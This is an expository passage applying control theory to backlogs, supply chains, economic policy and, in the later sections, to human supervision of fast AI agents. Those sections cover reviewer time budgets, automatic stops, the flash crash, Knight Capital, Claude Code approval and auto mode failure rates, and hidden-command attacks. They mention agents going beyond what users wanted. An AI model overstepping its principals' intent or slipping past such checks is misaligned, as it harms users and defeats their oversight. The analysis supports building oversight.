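The backlog now jumps by 1,000 claims, and the office adds enough staff to clear 0.56 percent of the excess per day. The backlog doesn't change for the first 90 days. The excess falls to 500 claims after 180 days and 125 after 270, and after 360 days the backlog is about 20 claims below the target. The backlog follows the same path as the gently steered dot in the first tracking example, with a delay of 90 days instead of 0.2 seconds.

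An impatient office that clears 2.2 percent per day reaches its target backlog after 135 days. But its staffing still reflects the original excess, so by day 225 the backlog is 1,500 claims below the target. The office's late staff cuts then let the backlog climb to about 2,100 claims above the target around day 395.

Gain times delay reaches its stability limit of 1.57 at a gain of 1.75 percent per day. At that gain the backlog swings forever, with a period of four times the delay, or 360 days. Managers could easily mistake this cycle for a seasonal one and never suspect that their own corrections cause it.

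If people who wait too long send in duplicate claims, any excess also grows by itself. Growth rate times delay must then stay below one, so simple proportional correction fails if the excess doubles in less than 0.693 × 90, or about 62 days. The range of workable corrections narrows well before that:

| Time for an excess to double | Smallest workable correction per day | Largest workable correction per day |
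|---|---|---|
| It does not grow by itself | just above 0 | 1.75% |
| 365 days | 0.19% | 1.63% |
| 180 days | 0.39% | 1.51% |
| 90 days | 0.77% | 1.29% |
| 70 days | 0.99% | 1.17% |
| Under 62 days | none | none |

These figures assume a constant 90-day delay and an office that responds only to the size of the excess, revises staffing every day, and can add or remove any number of staff. Real offices often do worse. If managers meet once every 90 days and act on the figures from the previous meeting, they lose control of anything that doubles in less than 90 days.

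An office could in theory lower the limit from 62 to 31 days by responding to how fast the backlog is growing. An office that kept an exact account of the staff already on their way could predict their effect and would have no fixed limit. The limit therefore depends heavily on whether people allow for corrections they have started but whose effects they cannot yet see.

### Why the human laws might carry over

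Many slow decisions have the same structure as tracking. Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, calls them stock management. A person wants to keep some quantity at a target but can change only what flows into it, and each change takes effect after a delay. Sterman's examples include a firm's inventory, a country's money supply, and the temperature of a shower.

A stock is a running total of what flows in minus what flows out, so the process is already an integrator, and a decision maker can control it with a simple proportional rule. Sterman proposed one:

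orders = expected demand + α × (target − stock − β × goods on order)

The fraction α, the counterpart of the operator's gain, is how much of the gap the person tries to close in each period. The fraction β is how much of the goods on order they take into account. Someone with a β of zero ignores each order until it arrives, so they keep ordering more to close the same gap.

If people do follow such a rule, and adjust α to suit the delay, their decisions would resemble tracking in more than the mathematics.

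### Skills, rules and knowledge

The main reason for doubt is that deliberate decisions may be a different kind of behaviour. In *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983), Jens Rasmussen, an engineer at Denmark's Risø laboratory, distinguished three levels:

- Skill-based behaviour is smooth and automatic, like riding a bicycle. The person uses what they see as a continuous signal and usually cannot explain how they do it.
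- Rule-based behaviour follows a stored procedure that a familiar situation sets off. A gauge reading serves as a sign that it is time for a particular procedure.
- Knowledge-based behaviour occurs when no procedure fits. The person has to state a goal, reason about how the system works and test possible plans, often in their head.

Rasmussen placed tracking experiments at the skill-based level but considered them unusual even at that level, because most skilled movement is too fast for feedback to correct directly. He questioned whether engineers could usefully extend control models to higher-level decisions, and wanted separate models for defined kinds of work.

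A describing function assumes that the response changes smoothly with the error. When people follow a rule, a small change in a reading may make no difference or may trigger a different procedure. When they reason from knowledge, their response depends on what they believe is happening. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators relied on a high water-level reading and an emergency procedure to conclude that the reactor had too much water, when it was losing water. One of them later told Congress that the indicators covered only the accidents the designers had anticipated. A gain and a delay can represent a correction that is too strong or too late, but they do not explain why someone corrects in the wrong direction.

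Tracking experiments also give the operator advantages that institutions usually lack. The operator sees the error on a screen, while a ministry sees an estimate that arrives late and may need revising. The experimenter sets one goal, but the members of a hospital board may disagree about whether to reduce waiting times or costs, and so have no single error to correct.

The process in the laboratory also stays the same. Even so, Mulder, Pool and colleagues (2016) point out in *Fundamental Issues in Manual Control Cybernetics* that the compensatory model fails if the target repeats a recognizable pattern, because people begin to anticipate it.

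Institutions also provide far less practice relative to the delay. Jackson's subjects tracked for five hours in all, about 90,000 times their own delay of roughly 0.2 seconds. For a manager whose corrections take 90 days, a thirty-year career is only about 120 times the delay, equivalent to about 24 seconds of tracking for Jackson's subjects.

### The beer game

Sterman tested the ordering rule with a board game in which four people run a supply chain for beer as retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Each week they fill the orders they receive and decide how much to order from the next person up the chain. Beer takes at least four weeks to arrive (three at the factory), and longer if the supplier has run out. Each case in stock costs 50 cents a week and each unfilled order costs a dollar. The players may not discuss their plans.

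Customers buy four cases a week until week 5, then eight a week for the rest of the game. Only the retailer sees these purchases. The players expect 50 weeks, but the game stops after about 36 so that nobody changes strategy as the end approaches.

Of the 48 games Sterman had records for, he kept the 11 without serious bookkeeping errors, which had 44 players. The discarded games tended to be slightly worse, so the sample slightly overstates how well people played. Even so, the average team's costs were ten times those of the ordering rule with well-chosen values and the same limited information. Orders and stocks oscillated with an average period of 21 weeks. Customers' weekly orders had risen by four cases, but the factory's rose by an average of 28 at their peak.

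Sterman then fitted the rule to each player's orders, and it explained 71 percent of the variance on average. The best values for both α and β were one, but the players' average β was only 0.34. Five of the 44 players took more than two-thirds of the goods on order into account.

One factory player had an α of 0.65 and a β of zero. With a three-week delay, gain times delay is 1.95, well above the limit of 1.57, so this way of ordering would produce growing swings even if demand were steady. The factory's orders reached 50 cases a week, and its stock later reached 69 cases. Another team's factory player counted everything on order and used an α of 0.35. That team's distributor also ordered up to 50 cases a week, but the factory's orders varied less.

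The length of the cycles also fits the mathematics reasonably well. With a four-week delay, a cycle of four delays would last 16 weeks. The observed 21 weeks would imply a delay of just over five weeks, which is plausible because suppliers often ran out of stock. The match is only approximate, since the four players affected one another and could not place negative orders.

The players' erratic changes from week to week also resemble the remnant. When Sterman replaced the players in a simulation with rules fitted to their decisions, costs fell by about 5 percent because the rules left out these changes.

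After the game, Sterman asked the players to sketch what customers had ordered. Most drew a large rise followed by a fall, and many blamed the customers for their losses. A perfect forecast would not stop a player from reordering beer that was already on order, though the players thought better forecasts would have helped.

### The same mistake with full information

The beer players could not see the whole chain, so their mistakes might have come from missing information. *Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making* (Sterman, 1989) describes an experiment that removed that explanation. Each of 49 people, including students, professional economists and company presidents, managed the industry that makes machinery in a simulated economy. The screen showed every quantity, participants could always view a graph of past values, and they had no time limit.

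Each person decided 36 times, once for every two years, how much new capacity to order. The industry had to make its own machinery as well as its customers', so ordering more capacity also increased demand. Customers' orders rose once, from 450 to 500 units, and then stayed constant.

| | Best possible | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Score (average gap between demand and capacity) | 19 | 591 |
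| First peak in capacity | 630 | 2,232 |
| Length of cycle | no cycle | 46 years |

One extreme result inflates these averages. Without it, the mean score is 432, still 23 times the best possible. Only four people brought the industry back into balance before the end. For 27 of the 49 people, the fitted rule showed no significant allowance for capacity already on order.

Sterman also simulated the rule with the participants' average values, and it produced large cycles like theirs. When he cut the link between orders and demand, the simulation settled quickly with the same rule and values. The participants were therefore using a rule that was reasonable for a simpler process than the one they were managing.

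Missing information may still matter more than forgetfulness in real markets. Sterman finds it hard to believe that managers forget what they have ordered, but each firm knows only its own plans, so nobody knows how much capacity the whole industry has on the way. United States production figures from 1947 to 1987 show swings that grow from consumer goods to raw materials, as they did from retailer to factory in the experiment, but other causes could produce the same pattern.

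### Whether people adapted to the dynamics

Trackers adapt their behaviour to the machine they control. They add lead for acceleration control, and they keep gain times delay below the stability limit. An experimenter has to vary the process that decision makers control to see whether they adapt in a similar way.

Diehl's *A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks* (1989) did this on a small scale and was a forerunner of Diehl and Sterman's *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making* (1995). Students adjusted production over 30 periods to keep an inventory at its target while sales wandered at random. Production also affected sales, and Diehl varied the strength, direction and delay (zero, two or four periods) of this effect across 13 conditions. Diehl told the students which condition they faced each time. Nine of the 13 students completed all 13 conditions.

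Diehl scored each trial by dividing the lowest achievable cost by the actual cost, so a perfect score is one. Scores averaged 0.70 without a side effect, about 0.6 with a weak one and just under 0.5 with a strong one, whether it raised or lowered sales. Diehl concluded that people adjusted their decisions too little as the feedback became stronger. The conclusion is tentative because the sample was small and Diehl had not yet analysed the students' decision rules.

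The delay had no measurable effect. Production changed the inventory at once and only the side effect on sales came late, so this result does not contradict the delay limit.

The students did fairly well overall. In 48 of the 117 trials, the cost was within 50 percent of the optimum. They chose the change in production rather than its level, so the inventory was under acceleration control, which is hard for a person with a joystick. Their scores improved significantly with practice.

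Sterman's participants had much less chance to learn than people in tracking experiments. A beer game lasts less than two of its 21-week cycles. A person tracking at 5 radians per second completes two cycles in 2.5 seconds, which is too soon to expect them to have adapted. The poor results therefore describe beginners and cannot show what people would do after thousands of cycles.

However, more experience may not be enough. In *Boom, Bust, and Failures to Learn in Experimental Markets*, people managed a new product repeatedly and still misjudged the feedback. The display does not seem to be the whole problem either. In *The effects of feedback format on dynamic decision making* (2002), people's stated reasons showed that they knew the task was complex but could not cope with it in either format tested.

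Sterman suggests that people learn when results come quickly and clearly. Inexperienced drinkers often drink too much because they ignore the alcohol they have not yet absorbed, and most gradually learn to allow for it. In many industries, learning the equivalent lesson would take longer than a manager stays in the job.

### Phillips and the government as controller

Economists had tried to apply control theory to institutions long before these experiments. Arnold Tustin, who had measured gun layers during the war, later wrote *The Mechanism of Economic Systems*. A. W. Phillips, who had trained as an electrical engineer before becoming an economist, reviewed the book. He had already built a machine that modelled the economy with flowing water.

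In 1954 Phillips treated the government as a feedback controller that adjusts its spending to keep national output at a target. He compared three ways of responding:

- A proportional policy responds to the present shortfall. Suppose private demand falls by 100 and the government spends an extra 1 for every 1 of remaining shortfall. Leaving out any further effects of the spending, output settles 50 below the target, because the extra spending would stop if the shortfall disappeared.
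- An integral policy responds to the accumulated shortfall. Spending keeps rising until output is back on target, but the policy is slow to reverse and tends to cause cycles.
- A derivative policy responds to how fast output is changing, which helps to damp the cycles.

Operators respond in the same three ways under velocity, position and acceleration control. Pilots learn the right mixture of these responses by practising, but Phillips had to calculate it from assumed delays. In 1957 he showed that the outcome depended heavily on the exact form of those delays. A policy that steadied one model of the economy could destabilize another, and governments did not know their own delays nearly well enough to choose the right policy.

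Phillips is now best known for a curve, published in 1958, that relates unemployment to wage growth in Britain over almost a century. Governments in the 1960s took it to mean they could get lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. According to Humphrey (1986), the relationship began to break down once policymakers tried to use it, an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical regularity collapses when authorities exploit it. The oil shocks of the 1970s also disturbed the relationship, so the policy was probably not the only cause of the breakdown.

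The dot in a tracking task moves the same way whatever the operator intends, but an economy changes in response to attempts to control it, because workers and firms that expect inflation ask for higher wages and prices. Phillips's more lasting contribution was to treat policy as a rule that acts over time and through delays. Economists then used the equations to study rules for government spending and, later, for stabilizing prices.

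### What transfers

An analyst can apply the mathematical limits on delay and growth to an institution after establishing how late its corrections take effect, how fast deviations grow, and whether it responds in proportion to them. The 62-day figure no longer applies if the institution forecasts well or accounts for corrections that have not yet taken effect. It still needs one bit of information for each doubling of the deviation, as long as the process is roughly linear.

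The numbers measured in tracking experiments do not apply to decisions or institutions. The effective delay of 0.2 seconds, the half second between changes of direction and the critical score of 6.7 all depend on human senses, nerves and muscles. An institution's delay comes largely from collecting figures, holding meetings and hiring people, so reorganizing the work can shorten it far more than training can shorten a pilot's.

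So far, the crossover model applies to decisions only by analogy. Splitting decisions into a fitted rule and a remnant worked well for the beer game players, but the model also predicts that people adapt to the process they control, and Sterman's participants showed little sign of adapting. An experimenter could test this by giving people the same stock task with delays of two, four and eight weeks, letting them practise for hundreds of simulated cycles, and estimating α and β for each delay. In McRuer and Krendel's two worked cases, the delay nearly doubled from velocity to acceleration control, but gain times delay rose only from 0.86 to 1.07. If practised decision makers similarly lowered α as the delay grew, or learned to count what was on order, the case for applying the model to decisions would be much stronger.

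Real institutions are harder to measure. An institution's past decisions help cause the present error, so comparing its decisions directly with that error would repeat the most common mistake in pilot measurements. The analyst needs an outside disturbance as a reference, such as unusually bad weather, and ideally a change in the delay, such as a switch from quarterly to monthly figures. At one cycle a year, recording as many cycles as a two-minute tracking run provides would take nearly a century, so analysts would have to compare many similar institutions at once.

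## Judging whether people can steer a fast AI-driven process

A company's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) may act several times a second, while the people responsible for supervising them need half a minute to check one action and several minutes to find the cause of a fault. The limits on delay, growth and the number of corrections still apply to this supervision, although the tracking laws do not describe it.

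### Six steps

An analyst can judge whether people can steer such a process by working through six steps:

1. Name the quantity to steer and its largest acceptable value. Nobody can measure "good behaviour", but staff can count the wrong account changes that they have not yet undone.
2. Estimate how fast errors grow, and whether they pile up at a constant rate or multiply.
3. Measure the full delay from the event to an effective correction. This includes the time for records to reach the screen, for a person to notice, understand and decide, and for the agents to obey. A rehearsal with a planted fault gives a better figure than a guess.
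4. Count how many corrections a person can make in an hour.
5. Check what the person sees, including how old the data are and whether the screen shows the limits.
6. Find the point after which nobody can undo the harm, and apply the supervisor's time-budget test to it.

If errors occur at a constant rate, the damage is the error rate times the delay. If each error leads to others, as when agents reuse one another's wrong results, the damage multiplies. With a delay of 3 minutes, errors that double every minute grow eightfold before anyone intervenes. The delay-times-growth limit means that, with this delay, a person who corrects in proportion to the damage cannot control anything that doubles in less than 0.693 × 3, or about 2.1 minutes.

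The fourth step sets a separate limit. A controller needs one bit for each doubling, so someone who makes one yes-or-no decision every 30 seconds can switch off a roughly linear process that doubles in less than 30 seconds but cannot stabilize it, however good their judgement.

### Ten actions a second and one reviewer

Suppose an online retailer uses agents to update customers' accounts. Together the agents take ten actions a second, and a reviewer needs 30 seconds to check one:

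actions taken per hour = 10 × 3,600 = 36,000

actions reviewed per hour = 3,600 / 30 = 120

share reviewed = 120 / 36,000 = 0.33 percent

The retailer would need 300 reviewers, working without a break, to check everything.

Checking a random sample of actions gives limited protection. On average, the agents take 300 harmful actions by the time the reviewer finds one, whatever share of actions the fault makes harmful. If the fault makes one action in 100 harmful, the reviewer finds a harmful one after an average of 100 reviews, or 50 minutes, and by then the agents have taken 30,000 actions. If it makes every action harmful, the first review finds one, but that review takes 30 seconds, during which the agents take 300 actions. These figures assume that the reviewer recognizes every harmful action they see.

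The retailer can do better by letting reversible actions go ahead and holding only the irreversible ones, such as emailing a customer, for approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use its Claude models, found that only 0.8 percent of agents' actions appeared irreversible. At that rate, the retailer's agents take 288 irreversible actions an hour, still too many for one reviewer, so the retailer also groups similar actions into batches of 12. The reviewer spends 30 seconds on what the actions in a batch have in common and opens two of them for 30 seconds each.

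| What the reviewer approves | Decisions per hour | Time for each | Review time needed per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 36,000 | 30 s | 300 hours |
| Irreversible actions, one by one | 288 | 30 s | 2.4 hours |
| Irreversible actions in batches of 12 | 24 | 90 s | 36 minutes |

Batching works well for catching a mistake that affects the whole batch. But if just one of the 12 actions is wrong, a reviewer who opens two of them has only a one-in-six chance of opening the wrong one.

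The reversible actions now run without approval, so they need a limit. Suppose the retailer's staff can restore 200 accounts a day, so the retailer accepts at most 200 wrong changes. If a fault makes every change wrong and a person takes 3 minutes to notice it and stop the agents, the agents will have made 1,800 wrong changes. An automatic check could instead compare each change with what the customer asked for, and pause the agents once 20 of the last 100 do not match. With the same fault, it would pause them after 2 seconds and 20 wrong changes. The reviewer could then take an hour to find the cause, because the only loss during the pause is the work the agents would have done.

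A fault that spoils 5 percent of the changes would almost never trigger this stop. If the reviewer also checks 12 random actions an hour, they find such a fault after about 100 minutes and 3,000 wrong changes. The retailer needs either a more sensitive stop, with more false alarms, or a way to restore thousands of accounts at once. It can't just add more sampling, because the batches and samples already take 42 minutes of each hour. That is 70 percent of the reviewer's time, and performance in the drone studies fell above that level.

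### The five-second pause of 6 May 2010

People had to solve this problem in automated trading long before they faced it with AI agents. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. A fund manager was using a program to sell E-Mini contracts, which are futures that follow the S&P 500 index. *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, FOW's trade-press account of the official findings, reports that the program sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45. Over the same minutes, investors who wanted to reduce their holdings sold a net 80,000 contracts, while those who wanted to add to theirs bought only about 50,000.

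At 2:45:28 the exchange's computers paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. CME Group, which runs the exchange, testified that the price then rose from about 1,056 to 1,097 in three minutes, a gain of nearly 4 percent. The selling program kept selling as the market rose, until 2:51.

A trading program can do a lot in five seconds, but a person can barely read a screen. The quotes people saw were also out of date. For more than five minutes from 2:44, the New York Stock Exchange's quotes in 1,665 securities arrived 5 to 20 seconds late, or more, according to ForexLive's *CFTC SEC panel issues report on May 6 flash crash* (2010). The pause therefore probably helped by interrupting programs that were reacting to one another's sales and by letting new buy orders arrive, rather than by giving people time to think.

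One recovery is not enough to show that the pause caused it, since nobody knows what the price would have done otherwise. The timing is still suggestive, particularly because the original seller had not stopped selling. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, advisers to the regulators thought the pause had worked well but might be too short if important news broke. Traders would then need time to work out what the news meant.

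US stock exchanges have a longer automatic halt of 15 minutes, which first applies when the S&P 500 has fallen by 7 percent. The exchanges used it in March 2020. The MWCB Working Group, which reviewed these market-wide circuit breakers, concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. A market can therefore use a short pause to interrupt trading programs and a longer one to give people time to respond.

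Understanding the event took far longer than the event itself. Twelve days later, the staffs of the CFTC and SEC, the US futures and securities regulators, published *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Regulators can set the rules for a trading pause in advance, but an event this fast leaves them no time to decide when to use one.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

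On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a US broker, lost over $460 million because its staff took about 45 minutes to stop a faulty program. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings, traces the fault to a technician who installed new software on only seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the market. On the eighth, the morning's orders triggered old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That code should have stopped trading once it had filled an order, but it kept going because Knight had moved the part that counted filled shares in 2005 and never retested the rest.

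The server kept sending orders for 212 customer requests that it had already filled, which led to over 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second. No one could have reviewed each trade, so people would have had to control Knight's total unwanted position instead. That position reached $3.5 billion in shares Knight had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold without owning them, growing by about $2.5 million a second on average. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected these trades, and at that rate the account passed the limit within the first second. But Knight had not linked the limit to anything that could block orders.

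Forty-five minutes is ample time to press a stop button, so slow reactions do not explain the loss. The staff failed at noticing, understanding and deciding:

- A Knight system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the fault, starting at 8:01, an hour and a half before the market opened. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read such messages.
- Senior staff saw a large position building up when the market opened. But their monitoring screen did not display the limits and fell behind during heavy trading. The account also mixed trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the position came from.
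- Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technicians looked for the fault while the system kept trading.

One attempted repair made things worse. The technicians removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which set off the old code on those servers too. Like the operators at Three Mile Island, they made the wrong correction because they misunderstood the process.

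Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute. If it had disconnected the system after five minutes, it might have lost around $50 million, although the loss may not have built up evenly. A working link between the account's limit and the order system would have stopped the trading almost at once, even if no one understood the fault.

An analyst could have found these weaknesses beforehand by asking what the screen showed and what happened at the limit. Knight even had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks quoted prices from leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not check whether its other systems could send wrong orders.

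### How people supervise AI agents

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, by default asks the user's permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Users accept 93 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic also describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

The 93 percent approval rate does not show how often people approve requests without reading them, because a careful reviewer would approve just as many if 7 percent of the requests were unwanted. To measure attention, an experimenter would have to plant requests that users should refuse and count how many they approved. Usage records are not enough because nobody knows how many of the approvals in them were mistakes.

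In the usage study, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for newer users. A turn is the agent's work from when it starts until it stops. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but by stepping in when something goes wrong instead of approving each action.

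The figures fit that account, but an interruption shows only that someone was watching, not that they caught the error in time or how many others they missed. Of the interruptions, 32 percent supplied missing technical information or corrections, and 17 percent came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from the rest at the start.

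People seem to supervise difficult work less closely. Among customers who build their own agents on Claude, human involvement was visible in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but 67 percent on complex ones. Claude classified these actions and could not see checks that customers made elsewhere, so the true shares may be higher. The agents make up for some of this by stopping to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code did so more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it.

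Another approach is to let an automatic check approve most actions. The programmer Simon Willison prefers this to constant confirmation requests, which he thinks clearly will not make people behave safely. Anthropic tested its version, called auto mode, on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and auto mode let 17 percent of them through. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 percent. In August 2026, Willison discussed newer figures and noted that auto mode would still have failed to prevent the action in 11 percent of cases.

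Auto mode also wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions. At ten actions a second, that rate would produce 144 wrong blocks an hour. If the retailer's reviewer spent 30 seconds on each, every hour of operation would require 72 minutes of review. Claude Code avoids this by telling the agent to find a safer way, and it involves the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

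### Nominal control and control by goals

Some people conclude from such numbers that human oversight of fast systems is often nominal. A reviewer who sees one action in 300, or who approves nearly everything, may mainly be there to take the blame. At Knight Capital, senior staff were watching the right account and had the authority to stop the trading, yet it continued for 45 minutes.

Others reply that nobody should expect a person to check every action. People could set an agent's goals and limits while machines handle everything that happens in seconds, as in a fly-by-wire aircraft. Anthropic likewise says that oversight requires being able to intervene when it matters, not approving every action.

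The comparison with aircraft may not hold for AI agents. Engineers have equations for an aircraft's dynamics, so before it flies they can calculate how fast a deviation will grow and the phase margin of the controller. No such equations exist for an agent whose next action depends on whatever text it has just read. An analyst can measure how often the agent fails on past tasks, but it may fail in new ways on a new task.

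The inner loop of an aircraft also corrects a signal that can be measured directly, such as pitch rate, whereas a user's intent can't be. In most of the auto mode failures that Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

Backup channels may also help less than they do in aircraft, because three copies of one AI model would tend to make the same mistakes, and so might a checker built from a similar model. Hostile instructions are another problem, and Willison worries most about attackers who hide commands in the material an agent reads. Unlike a gust that upsets an aircraft, an attacker can look for weaknesses in the system.

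Software agents have a great advantage over unstable aircraft because people can usually stop them. An agent can wait overnight for a decision, while an unstable aircraft needs constant control until it lands. Stopping an agent might leave a database half changed, but designers can plan for such problems by splitting the work into reversible steps.

Control by goals is therefore realistic when simple limits that don't depend on the AI keep any damage small and reversible until a person can respond. A spending cap or a restriction on which files an agent can access works even if nobody can predict what the agent will do. Without such limits, adding a reviewer with a stop button does little, and the sceptics are right to call the oversight nominal.

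### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include many used for hiring, credit scoring and policing, as well as safety components in some regulated products. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limitations, notice faults, guard against trusting its output too much, override its decisions and stop it safely. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

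The article sets no maximum response time or number of actions per reviewer, but it does require oversight measures that suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. A stop button that nobody could press in time would be hard to defend as effective oversight. The six steps would help a company show that people can intervene in time under its own arrangement. Speed alone does not bring a coding agent or trading program under the article.

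As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products a year later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. A company should check the current date for its type of system.

A rule that the SEC adopted in November 2010 concerns the fast loop more directly. It requires American brokers with direct access to the market to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders above preset financial limits. Each broker must also review its controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

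Knight was already subject to this rule when it lost the $460 million. Its staff had reviewed its controls in 2011 and concluded that they complied. Planting a fault would have been a better test than this review, in which staff largely listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the order system malfunctioned.

### Slowing the process down

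If people cannot respond fast enough and no automatic limit is good enough, the designer can still slow the process. If the retailer ran its agents at one action a second instead of ten, a 3-minute delay would lead to 180 wrong changes instead of 1,800, just under its limit of 200. In late 2026, AI companies were debating whether to slow the development of AI itself.

AI models already help build their successors. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already argued in September for slowing down so that work on preventing risks could keep up, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) then proposed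 that legislation include a speed limit, which would require a company that had trained a much stronger model to wait before using it to improve future ones. The wait would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could lengthen it substantially.

Such a wait can make control easier because it slows the process without delaying the corrections. Suppose each new model doubles the speed of AI research and a company takes 30 days to build the next one. Without a wait, research speed doubles every 30 days. With a 60-day wait, it doubles every 90 days if nothing else changes in the meantime. An institution with the benefits office's 90-day delay can control only a process that takes longer than about 62 days to double, so the wait would make this one just slow enough to control.

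In practice the effect is smaller, because companies can keep working with their previous model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated that the wait would postpone superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 126 days. They used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. Eli Lifland (2026), writing for that group in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. The two estimates are not independent, and Lifland stresses their uncertainty. But both fall well short of the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped pacing might provide.

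Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, as an experiment. In the invented example, this would lengthen the doubling time from 30 days to at most 44, still too short for the 90-day institution. The Straits Times sees the gap between 14 days and Amodei's 60 to 90 as a sign of commercial pressure. Häggström (2026) calls the commitment hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* and wants development to stop. Lifland also favours a pause, to give the United States time to negotiate a slowdown with China, but considers even 14 days useful practice. Amodei rejects a pause as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

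How much control a wait provides depends on what people do with it. Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and Amodei says this helped the company find and fix over 18,000 security issues. Lifland estimates that the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, so the repairs may be worth more than the delay. The length of the waiting period is best compared with the time evaluators need to test a model, agree on what the results mean and block its use if necessary. If that takes 90 days, a company that waits 14 days will already be using the model to build its successor when the evaluators finish.
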